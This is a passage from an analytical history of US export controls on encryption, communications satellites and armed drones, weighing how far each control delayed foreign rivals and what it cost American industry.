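The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had advised a simpler course earlier that year. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) summarises the council's report. The council's committee, which included people from intelligence, law and computer science, thought that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government allow exports of DES and relax other controls gradually, without abolishing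 them.

Key recovery made American products harder to sell. In 1998 a federal advisory group complained that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the U.S. government. The government then relaxed its export rules in stages.

| Date | What American firms could export, usually after a technical review |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, with a commitment to key recovery; key-recovery products of any key length |
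| May 1997 | Products of any key length designed for financial transactions |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without the commitment; any key length for American subsidiaries, insurers, health services and, with some limits, online merchants |
| January 2000 | Any key length for non-government users; retail products for all users |

The last step came in January 2000 with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which let programmers publish freely available source code if they sent the bureau a copy or an email with its web address. Firms still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and the bureau kept its restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. In October 2000 the government removed the distinction between government and private customers in 23 friendly countries. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export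 of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that industry saw the January rule as a victory.

### PGP

Individuals were spreading strong encryption across borders for years before companies could export it freely. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. That June someone posted it on Usenet, an international network of discussion groups. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann denied throughout that he had put it on the internet himself. His lawyer said he had given it to friends and wanted them to pass it on.

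The first version of PGP used Zimmermann's own cipher, which turned out to be weak. Programmers in several countries, including New Zealand and the Netherlands, helped write the second version, which came out in 1992 and used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. By September 1993 PGP was running on thousands of computers around the world, according to *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, a press report from that month.

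The same report describes how a grand jury had just demanded records from two American publishers of PGP. Zimmermann wrote in *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993) that he was the main target, and that customs officials had stepped up the investigation because the State Department had ruled that PGP was not exportable. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. One prosecutor stressed that the law had not changed and said anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

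The rule of December 1996 treated posting encryption software where foreigners could download it as an export, unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads. It did not cover source code in a printed book, although the same code on a disk needed a licence. In 1997 PGP's supporters therefore printed its source code as books, thousands of pages in all, and shipped them to Europe. Volunteers there scanned the pages and corrected the text to produce a working program.

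### What the Bernstein case decided

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. American export rules controlled ciphers but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short fixed-length output. Bernstein thought this was absurd, because a programmer could easily build a cipher around a hash function. Snuffle showed how in less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. It dropped the licence requirement for the paper only after he sued.

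In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint, a government check on speech before publication. American courts rarely allow such restraints, and the encryption rules lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. The president had no deadline for deciding applications that reached him, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

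The government had argued that it controlled source code because of what the code did, regardless of any ideas it expressed. The dissenting judge largely agreed, pointing out that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. The majority replied that expression that would otherwise be protected does not lose that protection by being useful. But it stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software was speech and expressed no view on object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell programs.

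The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, though people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. After the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original judges. The Commerce Department then told Bernstein that he could post his code. In April 2000 another appeals court, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It left open whether national security could justify the controls.

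The litigation probably added to the pressure for the liberalisation, though companies that wanted to sell abroad were also pressing for it. Bernstein's argument was of limited use to those companies because they mostly sold object code.

### The 1999 survey of foreign products

Hoffman and colleagues, working at George Washington University, identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES. The list included products from Russia, India and Iran.

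The survey updated a database that a security company had kept since 1993. The researchers posted requests for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, read trade magazines and searched the web. In three weeks they found 149 products that were not in the December 1997 version. Some were probably older products that the earlier survey had missed, so the figure overstates growth, but the researchers thought they would have found many more with more time.

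Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which then owned PGP. The products were real despite these interests, but the method counted a program with ten customers the same as one with ten million. Based on products they had bought or downloaded over the years, the researchers judged foreign and American products about equal in quality on average. The 1997 database had also listed 963 American products, more than all other countries combined.

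The survey's account of individual companies better shows the effect of the controls. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold software that raised the encryption in exported American browsers from 40 to 128 bits for online banking. By 1998, according to the federal advisory group, it had half the European market for internet banking software. Other firms advertised that American law did not apply to them. Some American companies bought foreign cryptography firms and kept the staff abroad so that the companies could export from there.

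### Whether the controls failed

James Lewis, the Commerce Department official listed as the contact in both the 1996 and 2000 rules, now considers the controls a failure. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended, and that the controls did not affect opponents' capabilities.

The first claim seems exaggerated. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American companies still dominated the world software market. Brokat did well by selling an add-on for American browsers rather than a replacement. Lewis himself says that American firms outcompeted their foreign rivals once the controls were gone, which suggests that they had not fallen far behind.

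He is more convincing about opponents' capabilities, at least those of governments. Soviet cryptographers had designed a national cipher with a 256-bit key by the 1970s, long before PGP. Any state with good mathematicians could do something similar, and after 1991 a drug smuggler could download PGP.

Most people, however, use whatever cipher comes with their browser or email program, and in the 1990s that program was usually American. According to the same 1996 study, export controls may have discouraged American firms from improving the security of general-purpose software. Companies did not want to develop and support two versions of each product. Even in the United States, many people used the weak international version of Netscape's browser because getting the strong one took extra steps.

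As a compromise, the American software company Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international edition of Notes, its email and office program, but gave the NSA 24 bits of each key. The agency then had to search only the remaining 40 bits. Swedish officials who used Notes were surprised to learn of this in 1997.

Netscape introduced encrypted web connections in late 1994, and American firms could not freely export browsers with strong encryption until January 2000. The export controls could therefore have delayed strong encryption in ordinary foreign browsers by at most about five years. The delay they caused was probably shorter, because early websites had little demand for encryption and it slowed their servers. A patent also restricted the main public-key method in the United States until September 2000. Most websites still did not encrypt their pages long after the controls ended, and encrypted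 pages did not make up half of those Firefox users loaded until around the beginning of 2017.

Weak encryption also outlasted the rules that had required it. Software for encrypted web connections in the 1990s included "export-grade" options, with public keys of 512 bits, so that American products could be sold abroad. These options had little purpose after 2000, but many servers still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the victim's network, such as a café's wifi, could alter the opening messages of a connection so that the server offered its export-grade key, which several major browsers wrongly accepted. Breaking that key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. About a quarter of all servers with encrypted web pages were vulnerable, including the one that hosted the NSA's public website.

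A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It targeted the export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method. Most vulnerable servers used one of the same two primes, and after about a week of calculation for one prime, an attacker could break each connection that used it in a minute or two. About 8% of the most popular encrypted websites were vulnerable. Researchers discovered both problems, and there is little public evidence that criminals exploited them. But the export restriction was still making Americans and foreigners less safe fifteen years after officials had abandoned it.

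Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much useful information the controls allowed those agencies to collect. The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who were determined to get it, but they may have been fairly successful at keeping it from people who gave it no thought, which was part of what the NSA wanted.

### Easy to obtain, hard to use well

Anyone who could download an encryption program could keep and copy it. PGP reached foreign users the year it was released. From 1997, a free Australian program called Fortify could unlock strong encryption in exported Netscape browsers.

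By the end of the 1990s, many countries also produced encryption products. When the American government invited designs for a successor to DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians. Few people can design a good cipher, but any programmer can use a published one, so most countries did not need their own cryptographers to make encryption products.

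Effective use came much later. In a 1999 study, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve volunteers 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with PGP. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. Strong encryption of personal messages became common only when companies made it automatic, as WhatsApp did for more than a billion people in 2016.

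## Commercial satellites: one product under two licensing systems

In November 1996, the Clinton administration moved both encryption and commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Congress returned the satellites to the State Department in 1999, and most of them went back to Commerce in 2014. Few products have switched between licensing systems like this, so satellites offer the closest thing to a before-and-after test of strict licensing.

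A communications satellite receives signals from the ground and sends them back down over a wide area. The largest ones orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, where they stay above the same point on the ground as the Earth rotates. The same satellite can carry both television channels and military orders.

### What changed for an exporter

According to Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, the State Department began applying its munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to commercial satellites in 1976.

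| Period | Who licensed American commercial communications satellites |
|---|---|
| 1976 to 1996 | State Department, though Commerce licensed some of them by 1994 |
| November 1996 to March 1999 | Commerce Department |
| March 1999 to November 2014 | State Department |
| Since November 2014 | Commerce Department for most, with sales to China still banned |

Under the Commerce rules, a company with an export licence could generally discuss the satellite with foreign engineers without further approval, but ITAR required approval for those talks as well. The FAA, which licenses American space launches, adds in its *Semi-Annual Launch Report* (2010) that ITAR limited what manufacturers could tell their customers and insurers. From 1999 the Defense Department could veto a sale, while Commerce could only comment. The State Department also had to notify Congress of contracts worth $50 million or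 more.

ITAR also applied to American parts after they left the United States. A French company that put one controlled American component in a satellite needed the U.S. government's permission to send the finished satellite to a launch site in China.

Waiting times may have been less of a problem than exporters claimed. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of satellite exports up to 2003, cites a 2001 government audit that found similar processing times at the two departments. But average times are a poor guide to the risk of a refusal, which could leave an operator with a finished satellite and no rocket.

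Launches from China needed special permission under both systems. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress banned exporting satellites for launch from China unless the president waived the ban in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects.

### Three lost satellites

American companies wanted to launch satellites on Chinese rockets because the rockets were cheap, and because the space shuttle stopped carrying commercial satellites after the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. The Reagan administration agreed to Chinese launches in 1988. The risk was clear from the start, since China had developed its Long March rockets from its long-range missiles and the same state organisations built both.

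Rockets carrying satellites made by Hughes exploded in 1992 and 1995, and Hughes investigated both failures, according to the House Select Committee that later examined these exports. In February 1996 a new type of Long March rocket, carrying a satellite made by Loral, tipped over as it left the launch pad and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. China reported six deaths, but other estimates were about 100.

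Insurers would not cover further launches until outside engineers reviewed China's explanation of the 1996 crash. A Loral vice-president chaired the review, and two Hughes engineers took part. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. The reviewers objected that this did not explain all the flight data, named two other places the fault might be, and recommended tests. The Chinese engineers ran the tests, dropped the broken-wire explanation and traced the failure to an amplifier in one of those two places. A Loral engineer had faxed the reviewers' report to Beijing without US government approval, and a Pentagon export analyst found out from a trade newspaper.

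Hughes had spent about six months investigating the 1995 explosion. A single Commerce official cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department. Defense officials later concluded that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to correct their calculations of the forces on a rocket and its nose cone in flight.

These events do not show that the State Department was the safer licensing authority. Hughes was working under a Commerce licence in 1995, but the State Department had licensed the Loral launch, and the State Department's licences did not cover a failure investigation. Both investigations took place before the transfer of November 1996. Hoffner wrongly places the 1996 crash after the transfer.

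### The Cox Report

The New York Times reported in April 1998 that Loral and Hughes were under criminal investigation. Two months earlier, Clinton had granted a waiver for another Loral satellite. Loral's chairman was a major Democratic donor, which added to the scandal. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision. That October, Congress ordered that satellite export licensing return to the State Department from 15 March 1999.

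Congress passed the law before the Cox Report, though people often attribute the change to the report. The House committee, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, had five Republicans and four Democrats. It unanimously approved a classified report in December 1998 and published a declassified version in May 1999. The committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had illegally given China know-how that made its rockets more reliable and would be useful for future ballistic missiles. It cleared Motorola of a separate accusation, that the company had helped China design a device for releasing several satellites that might have been adaptable for warheads.

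There is fairly good evidence that the American engineers helped China's space programme. China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 1996 to the end of 2002, and a Loral executive said in 1997 that Chinese companies were using foreign know-how to improve their rockets. Government reviewers worried most about China's exposure to Western methods of finding faults, since engineers can apply these to any rocket. But after three public failures China had its own reasons to improve its quality control, so the American advice cannot explain the whole run of successes.

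The benefit to Chinese missiles is much less certain. The CIA compared 11 kinds of technology used in rockets and missiles and judged six to be the same in both, four to be similar, and only the warhead to be unique to missiles. Yet the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had deployed, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any improvement was incremental.

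Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) argued in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University, that the committee had made factual errors and exaggerated how much American technology had sped up a new Chinese missile. They also found no credible evidence that China had stolen missile technology, according to Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying, They Beg to Differ*. That finding does not settle the Loral and Hughes cases, because the complaint there was that American engineers had helped voluntarily. The Chinese government denied needing the help. In a rebuttal republished by FAS (1999), it said that it had kept using the same type of nose cone without reinforcing it and that every later launch had succeeded.

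Some critics thought the launches had benefited the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was* reports that Lewis Franklin, one of the Stanford researchers, credited the launches with American dominance of the Asian satellite market. James Lewis, the former Commerce official, argues in his CEPA article that they also let dozens of American experts inspect Chinese rockets.

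No court tested the evidence. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes in 2002. In civil settlements, Loral agreed to pay $20 million. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million. Both sums included spending on the companies' own export compliance.

### "ITAR-free" satellites

After 1999 the State Department generally refused to let American satellite technology go to China, which effectively shut China out of the commercial launch market, according to SpaceNews. In 2001 the French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, announced that it would build satellites without ITAR-controlled parts so that customers could launch them on any rocket. The first launched on a Chinese Long March rocket in April 2005.

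That December, China's state satellite operator ordered another, Chinasat 6B, for television broadcasting (*Alcatel wins Chinese satellite contract* (2005)). Avoiding American parts added only about 6% to its cost, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Thales Builds ITAR-Free Satellite for China Avoiding ITAR Components*. But Thales ruled out building all its satellites this way, because its alternative suppliers could not increase deliveries quickly enough. In 2011 a Long March rocket launched a satellite built without American parts for the French operator Eutelsat (Connectivity Business News).

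The satellites did contain controlled American parts. According to Hoffner, a State Department investigation found that several American suppliers had sold components to Thales without the required licences, and Thales had dropped the product line by 2013. European industry had therefore not replaced American components as fully as the advertising suggested, and part of the apparent foreign availability came from a failure to enforce the American rules.

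### The American market share

American manufacturers lost a large part of the market soon after the 1999 change, but the size of the loss depends on the measure.

| Measure | Years | American share |
|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 1996–98 | 63% |
| | 2002–05 | 41% |
| | 2013 | 69% |
| Orders for geostationary satellites, American and European makers only | 1997 | 76% |
| | 2000 | 45% |

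Time's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry* reports that manufacturers also complained of a fall in share from 80% to 41% over the 11 years after the change. The 41% appears to be the old figure for 2002–05, because Hoffner shows that the revenue share had already returned to its earlier level by 2009.

The revenue figures are a poor measure of ITAR's effect. They count a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so many of the satellites behind the 63% were ordered before the transfer to Commerce in 1996. "ITAR-free" satellites explain almost none of the fall to 41%, because the first one was not launched until 2005. By 2013 the American share was higher than before the fall, even though ITAR still applied. The figures also include satellites that American firms build for the US government, for which foreign firms can rarely compete.

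The late 1990s were also an unusually good time for American manufacturers. Iridium, an American satellite-telephone company, put 88 satellites into orbit between 1997 and 1999, then went bankrupt. Its competitor Globalstar also went bankrupt. Worldwide commercial launches fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. American firms lost market share as well as sales because they had supplied so many of the failed projects.

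The figures for orders are harder to attribute to other causes. They imply that American firms won 19 of 25 orders in 1997 and 13 of 29 in 2000, so European firms went from six orders to 16. This happened just after the 1999 change, while the market was still growing and before the worst of the slump. But the sample is small, with fewer than 30 orders in each year, and the American industry association that supplied the figures wanted looser rules. The euro was also very weak in 2000, which made European satellites cheaper.

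Estimates of lost sales have a similar weakness. In a 2007 government survey, companies blamed ITAR for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of the industry's foreign total. The Space Review, drawing on conversations with executives, put manufacturers' losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. The executives knew which contracts they had lost but could not be sure why, and they had an interest in blaming the rules.

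American firms probably lost some orders because of ITAR, especially from customers who wanted a Chinese launch, but ITAR is unlikely to account for most of the fall. Sales after the 2014 change are not a clear test of its effect, because Congress kept the ban on China, which had been the main market for "ITAR-free" satellites. Orders for large communications satellites also fell sharply in the following years, and SpaceX then began building thousands of small ones for its own network.

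### How long the controls delayed China

Hwang and Weinstein (2022) studied the satellite controls in *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They conclude that the controls reshaped supply chains and limited China's access for a time, which was possible because the suppliers were concentrated in a few countries. But the controls only slowed China, and they became much less effective as satellite technology grew more common. Hwang and Weinstein think controls can help delay a motivated rival's access to a technology but can't prevent it. They expect this approach to be even less effective for AI.

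The clearest delay was in China's launch business. Between June 1999 and April 2005, China launched no Western-built communications satellites, a gap of almost six years. The controls probably caused most of that gap, although China would have lost some customers in the slump anyway.

The delay is harder to estimate for satellites themselves. In early 1999 the Clinton administration refused to let Hughes export a $450 million mobile-telephone satellite because it feared that the Chinese army would use it. Loral's Chinasat 8, due for launch that May, never received its licence. Chinese state operators could buy European satellites instead, but Chinasat 6B did not reach orbit until 2007.

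China's main satellite builder, the China Academy of Space Technology, had hoped to sell satellites of international standard by 2000, but it did not deliver its first export, to Nigeria, until 2007. American controls probably contributed to the delay, and the United States had refused parts for an earlier Chinese satellite in 1991. But the academy had also been behind in stabilising and steering satellites, and its first satellite of the new type failed in orbit in 2006. By May 2018 it had exported ten communications satellites by its own count, according to SpaceWar's *China's communication satellites occupy niche in world market* (2018). Two of these went to a Hong Kong company partly owned by a Chinese state firm.

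The controls also encouraged other countries to rely less on American suppliers. Lewis says the European Union subsidised its own component makers, and that some smaller American suppliers left the business. Hoffner replies that Europe and China had military and economic reasons to build up their space industries anyway. Both Europe and China had begun launching test satellites for their own navigation systems by the mid-2000s, and neither system was a response to rules on communications satellites.

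### Selling pictures instead of satellites

The United States took a different approach to satellite photography, where a company can sell the pictures and keep the satellite. Congress opened the business to private firms in 1984 under strict rules (Merten 2025, *The Commercial-National Security Dilemma*). A firm's operating licence limited how sharp its pictures could be, even for private customers in the United States. Sharpness is usually measured by resolution, the width of ground that each dot in the picture covers.

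Foreign competition repeatedly led the United States to let its companies sell more detailed images. France began selling 10-metre images in 1986, and Russia offered 2-metre images in 1992. In 1994 the Clinton administration made it possible for American companies to sell images at about 1 metre, and officials later allowed half a metre. A French company was selling half-metre images by 2012, and in 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the American limit to 25 centimetres. Since 2020 the department has generally placed few restrictions on a new American satellite if foreign companies already sell comparable images.

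Officials did not always update limits on American firms as foreign products improved. A 1996 law barred these firms from selling sharper satellite images of Israel than customers could buy elsewhere. The government kept the limit at a resolution of 2 metres until 2020, years after foreign companies had begun offering much sharper images.

The United States was more reluctant to export the imaging satellites themselves. Lewis says that officials preferred to sell images because this gave them more control over access, and that foreign satellite makers won sales as a result of their caution. The US government used this control in March 2025, when it briefly stopped Ukraine from getting commercial images through a US government service. Ukraine had another source, because a Ukrainian charity had bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE in 2022.

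### Renting, owning and building satellites

Chinese customers kept some access to American communications satellites after 1999. In 2003, an American rocket launched an American-built satellite from Florida for AsiaSat, a Hong Kong operator partly owned by a Chinese state company. Another Hong Kong operator, APT, ordered a satellite from Loral but planned to launch it from China. Loral then bought a half share in the satellite, and the two companies arranged a launch with an American-based firm instead. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Loral might not need an export licence if it owned the satellite and leased its use to APT.

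Countries with no satellite industry can buy satellites, and China has sold them to several, including Nigeria, Venezuela and Laos. Production has spread much less than ownership. Only a handful of countries can build large communications satellites, and many manufacturers still depend on foreign parts.

Owning a satellite has not always brought much benefit. Nigeria's first Chinese-built communications satellite lost power in 2008, about 18 months after launch, and the country did not get a replacement until 2011.

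China's armed forces had more success. In 1999 the Pentagon thought the Chinese military might have to rely on foreign satellite services in a war, but in January 2000 China launched its first military communications satellite for a new command network. In 2003 a Chinese space-industry newspaper reported that the military had used satellites, including weather satellites, to follow the American war in Iraq and photograph damaged runways.

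## Armed drones: restrained American sales and new suppliers

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A pilot in Nevada can fly one over Afghanistan through a satellite link. Large drones also have civilian uses, such as watching forest fires. The United States first fired missiles from a drone, the Predator, in combat in 2001, and ten years later only Britain and Israel also had armed drones. Dozens of countries have them now. Few bought them from the United States, and most bought them from China or Turkey. Soldiers in Ukraine have also made weapons out of drones sold in shops.

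### A missile rule that also covered drones

In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan and the four largest West European economies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of shared export guidelines that is not a treaty. It now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the regime divides exports into two categories. Category I includes any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and should never export factories for making them. Category II includes other unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 km, which members have more freedom to approve.

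According to Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, cited in Spector (2018), *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, the negotiators chose 500 kg because a fairly crude nuclear weapon weighs about that much, and 300 km because it was the strategic distance in the smallest regions where they thought a nuclear war likely. Officials also consider how an aircraft could trade off payload and range. A drone that carries 400 kg for 2,000 km may be able to carry 500 kg for 300 km if it takes off with less fuel, which would put it in Category I.

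The negotiators had little reason to treat drones separately. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann recount in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) that most drones in 1987 were either one-way targets for missile tests or very short-range surveillance aircraft. The regime exempts piloted aircraft such as the F-16 fighter, which can deliver a nuclear bomb, but covers the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, which carries about 1,700 kg and flies at roughly half the speed of an airliner.

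In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then the State Department official responsible for arms control, made the American government's case that the rule had become obsolete. He blamed the regime's fixed technical thresholds. Limits on computer exports had become outdated because ordinary machines kept getting faster. The drone threshold became outdated for a different reason. A crude nuclear bomb still weighs roughly 500 kg, but many aircraft that can carry that weight are now poorly suited to a nuclear attack.

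### American sales and refusals

According to the Stimson Center, by 2017 the United States had sold armed drones, or drones the buyer could arm, to only five countries: Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Horowitz and his co-authors name France as the only country to which the United States exported armed drones between 2011 and 2019. The lists differ because Britain already had armed drones by 2011 and several other buyers flew theirs unarmed. The Congressional Research Service also lists Germany as a buyer of Category I drones, but that category includes surveillance aircraft.

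Even close allies waited years for armed drones. France ordered Reapers in 2013 but did not fly them armed until the end of 2019, and at one point it needed American permission to do so. Under a policy announced in 2015, buyers had to promise to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition if a buyer broke these promises.

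The United States refused requests for armed drones from Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and all four bought Chinese ones. The MTCR did not strictly require any of these refusals. Ford points out that its presumption of denial can be overcome and that each government makes the final decision, although most members had come to treat the guideline as a ban.

### Jordan buys from China

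Jordan was a close American ally with well-trained forces, and from 2014 it was fighting Islamic State, which held territory in neighbouring Iraq and Syria. RUSI, a London defence institute, reports that the United States would not sell Jordan even the Predator XP, an unarmed model that the UAE had bought. Both countries' applications fell under the same MTCR guidelines, so the refusal must also have had other causes.

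In May 2015 Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman, wrote to President Obama that China was in Jordan to discuss an urgent sale of armed drones. Hunter was from the San Diego area, where General Atomics builds the Predator and Reaper. War News Updates' *After Being Refused by the U.S. Jordan Seeks Missile-Firing Drones From China* (2015) reproduces a Washington Times report on the letter. Jordan acquired CH-4Bs, Chinese drones similar to early Predators, in about 2016. It evidently had more than the two that RUSI mentions as a rumour, because its air force advertised six for sale in June 2019, according to The National Interest's *One Nation Is Selling Off Its Chinese Combat Drones* (2019).

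*The Week in Defense, June 6-13, 2019* (DiMascio, 2019) noted that Jordan had reportedly been disappointed with the aircraft's performance. An article in *The National Interest* suggested that Jordan might also still be hoping for American drones. The American refusal probably delayed Jordan by no more than a year or two, but it left the country with aircraft it wanted to get rid of after three years.

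Iraq had similar trouble with its CH-4s. In 2015 its air force used one against Islamic State in Ramadi. The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) calls this the first successful combat use of a Chinese-made armed drone. Iraq had more than ten CH-4s, but by 2019 American inspectors reported that maintenance problems had left only one fully ready for missions.

### China, Israel and Turkey

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), the best public count of sales, lists 633 transfers of military drones, most of them unarmed, between 1995 and September 2023. China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries from 2018 onwards.

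| Supplier | Relation to the MTCR | Well-known models | Share of the 69 armed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Member since 1997 | Bayraktar TB2 | 65% |
| China | Outside, but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines | Wing Loong, CH-4 | 26% |
| United States | Founding member | Predator, Reaper | 8% |
| Israel | Outside, but promised Washington to follow the guidelines | Heron TP, Hermes | Left out of this comparison |

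Israel was an early exporter and sold military drones to 39 countries between 2001 and 2023, compared with 30 for Turkey and 19 for China. Most of these drones were for surveillance. Until 2022, Israel's military censor did not let the press report that the country itself used armed drones, so the public record of its armed drone exports is probably incomplete. Israel could not sell to many Arab states because it had no diplomatic relations with them.

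China entered the export market in about 2011. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites figures from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms sales, showing that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over roughly the next decade. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025) names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt as the main buyers, and notes that only Pakistan buys large amounts of other Chinese weapons. The analyst Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019), described Chinese models as less capable than American ones but available to almost any state that wanted them.

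China says its export models fall just below Category I. The Wing Loong II, for example, carries 480 kg of weapons. But according to press and expert reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, China exports Category I drones. The trade-off between fuel and payload could explain part of the disagreement.

Turkey had tried to buy armed American drones and failed, partly because of opposition in Congress. The Turkish firm Baykar then developed the TB2, first test-fired weapons from it in 2015, and sold it to Qatar in 2018 and Ukraine in 2019. Sales rose quickly after the TB2 was used in wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought armed TB2s.

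The MTCR explains why the United States sold so few Reapers better than it explains why Turkey came to dominate the market. CNAS attributes the rise of both China and Turkey to America's adherence to the regime, and Ford complained that the regime gave the market to countries outside it, but Turkey is a member. Turkey could export the TB2 fairly freely because the aircraft carries only about 150 kg. American firms could also have designed a small armed drone for export, although they would still have needed approval under American arms-sales policy.

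Few reliable prices are public, and most contracts include much more than aircraft. In 2021 Poland agreed to pay $270 million for 24 TB2s with ground stations, training and other equipment, or about $11 million per aircraft. In February 2024 the US government notified Congress of a possible sale to India of 31 MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, for up to $3.99 billion, or about $129 million each. The MQ-9B flies much further and carries more than the TB2, and the Indian package included missiles and bombs. Even so, a country with a small defence budget could afford only the TB2.

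### Who acquires armed drones

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann recorded which countries obtained armed drones in each year from 1994 to 2019. They tested whether factors such as a country's political system and the threats it faced affected its chance of getting them. Through 2010, the difference between democracies and non-democracies was not statistically significant. From 2011 to 2019, when 18 countries obtained armed drones, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to do so. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies when they first did so.

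The authors attribute the change largely to China's arrival as a supplier, because China places fewer conditions on how buyers use their weapons. The four customers that the United States turned down fit this explanation well. The comparison over time is weaker evidence, because only three countries had armed drones before 2011, too few to show much about political systems. The Arab uprisings also began in 2011, and the wars that followed in Libya, Syria, Yemen and Iraq gave nearby governments, most of them undemocratic, new reasons to want drones just as China began selling them.

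The article also argues that American restrictions put democratic allies at a disadvantage. It gives little evidence that many democracies asked and were refused, and democracies could often buy from Israel. Three of the four customers it names as refused were monarchies, so American policy may have been denying drones to roughly the kind of government it was meant to exclude.

### What it takes to use them

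Gilli and Gilli (2016) argue in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* that owning an armed drone does not make a country good at drone warfare, because advanced drones are hard to design and build, and using them requires organisations and infrastructure that most countries lack. A large drone may need satellite links, secure bases, crews working in shifts, analysts to study the video and other aircraft to protect it. They found that even Britain, France and Germany had struggled to produce or adopt such drones. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), an extract from the article, they concluded that drones were unlikely to shift military power between countries. Their argument is close to adoption capacity theory, which also stresses money and organisation.

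The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh seemed to contradict Mauro and Andrea Gilli. Azerbaijan, a middle-income country with little drone industry, destroyed many Armenian tanks and guns with TB2s and Israeli loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it). The Gillis and three co-authors replied in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022), which studied this war and those in Libya and Syria. It concluded that drones are vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming and need support from other forces. Armenia's defences were mostly Soviet-era systems that were poor at finding small, slow aircraft.

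Ukraine's experience with the TB2 supports them. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, its TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence launchers, but once Russia organised its defences and jamming, Ukraine could rarely use them near the front. Horowitz and his co-authors agree that drones of this type are fairly easy to shoot down.

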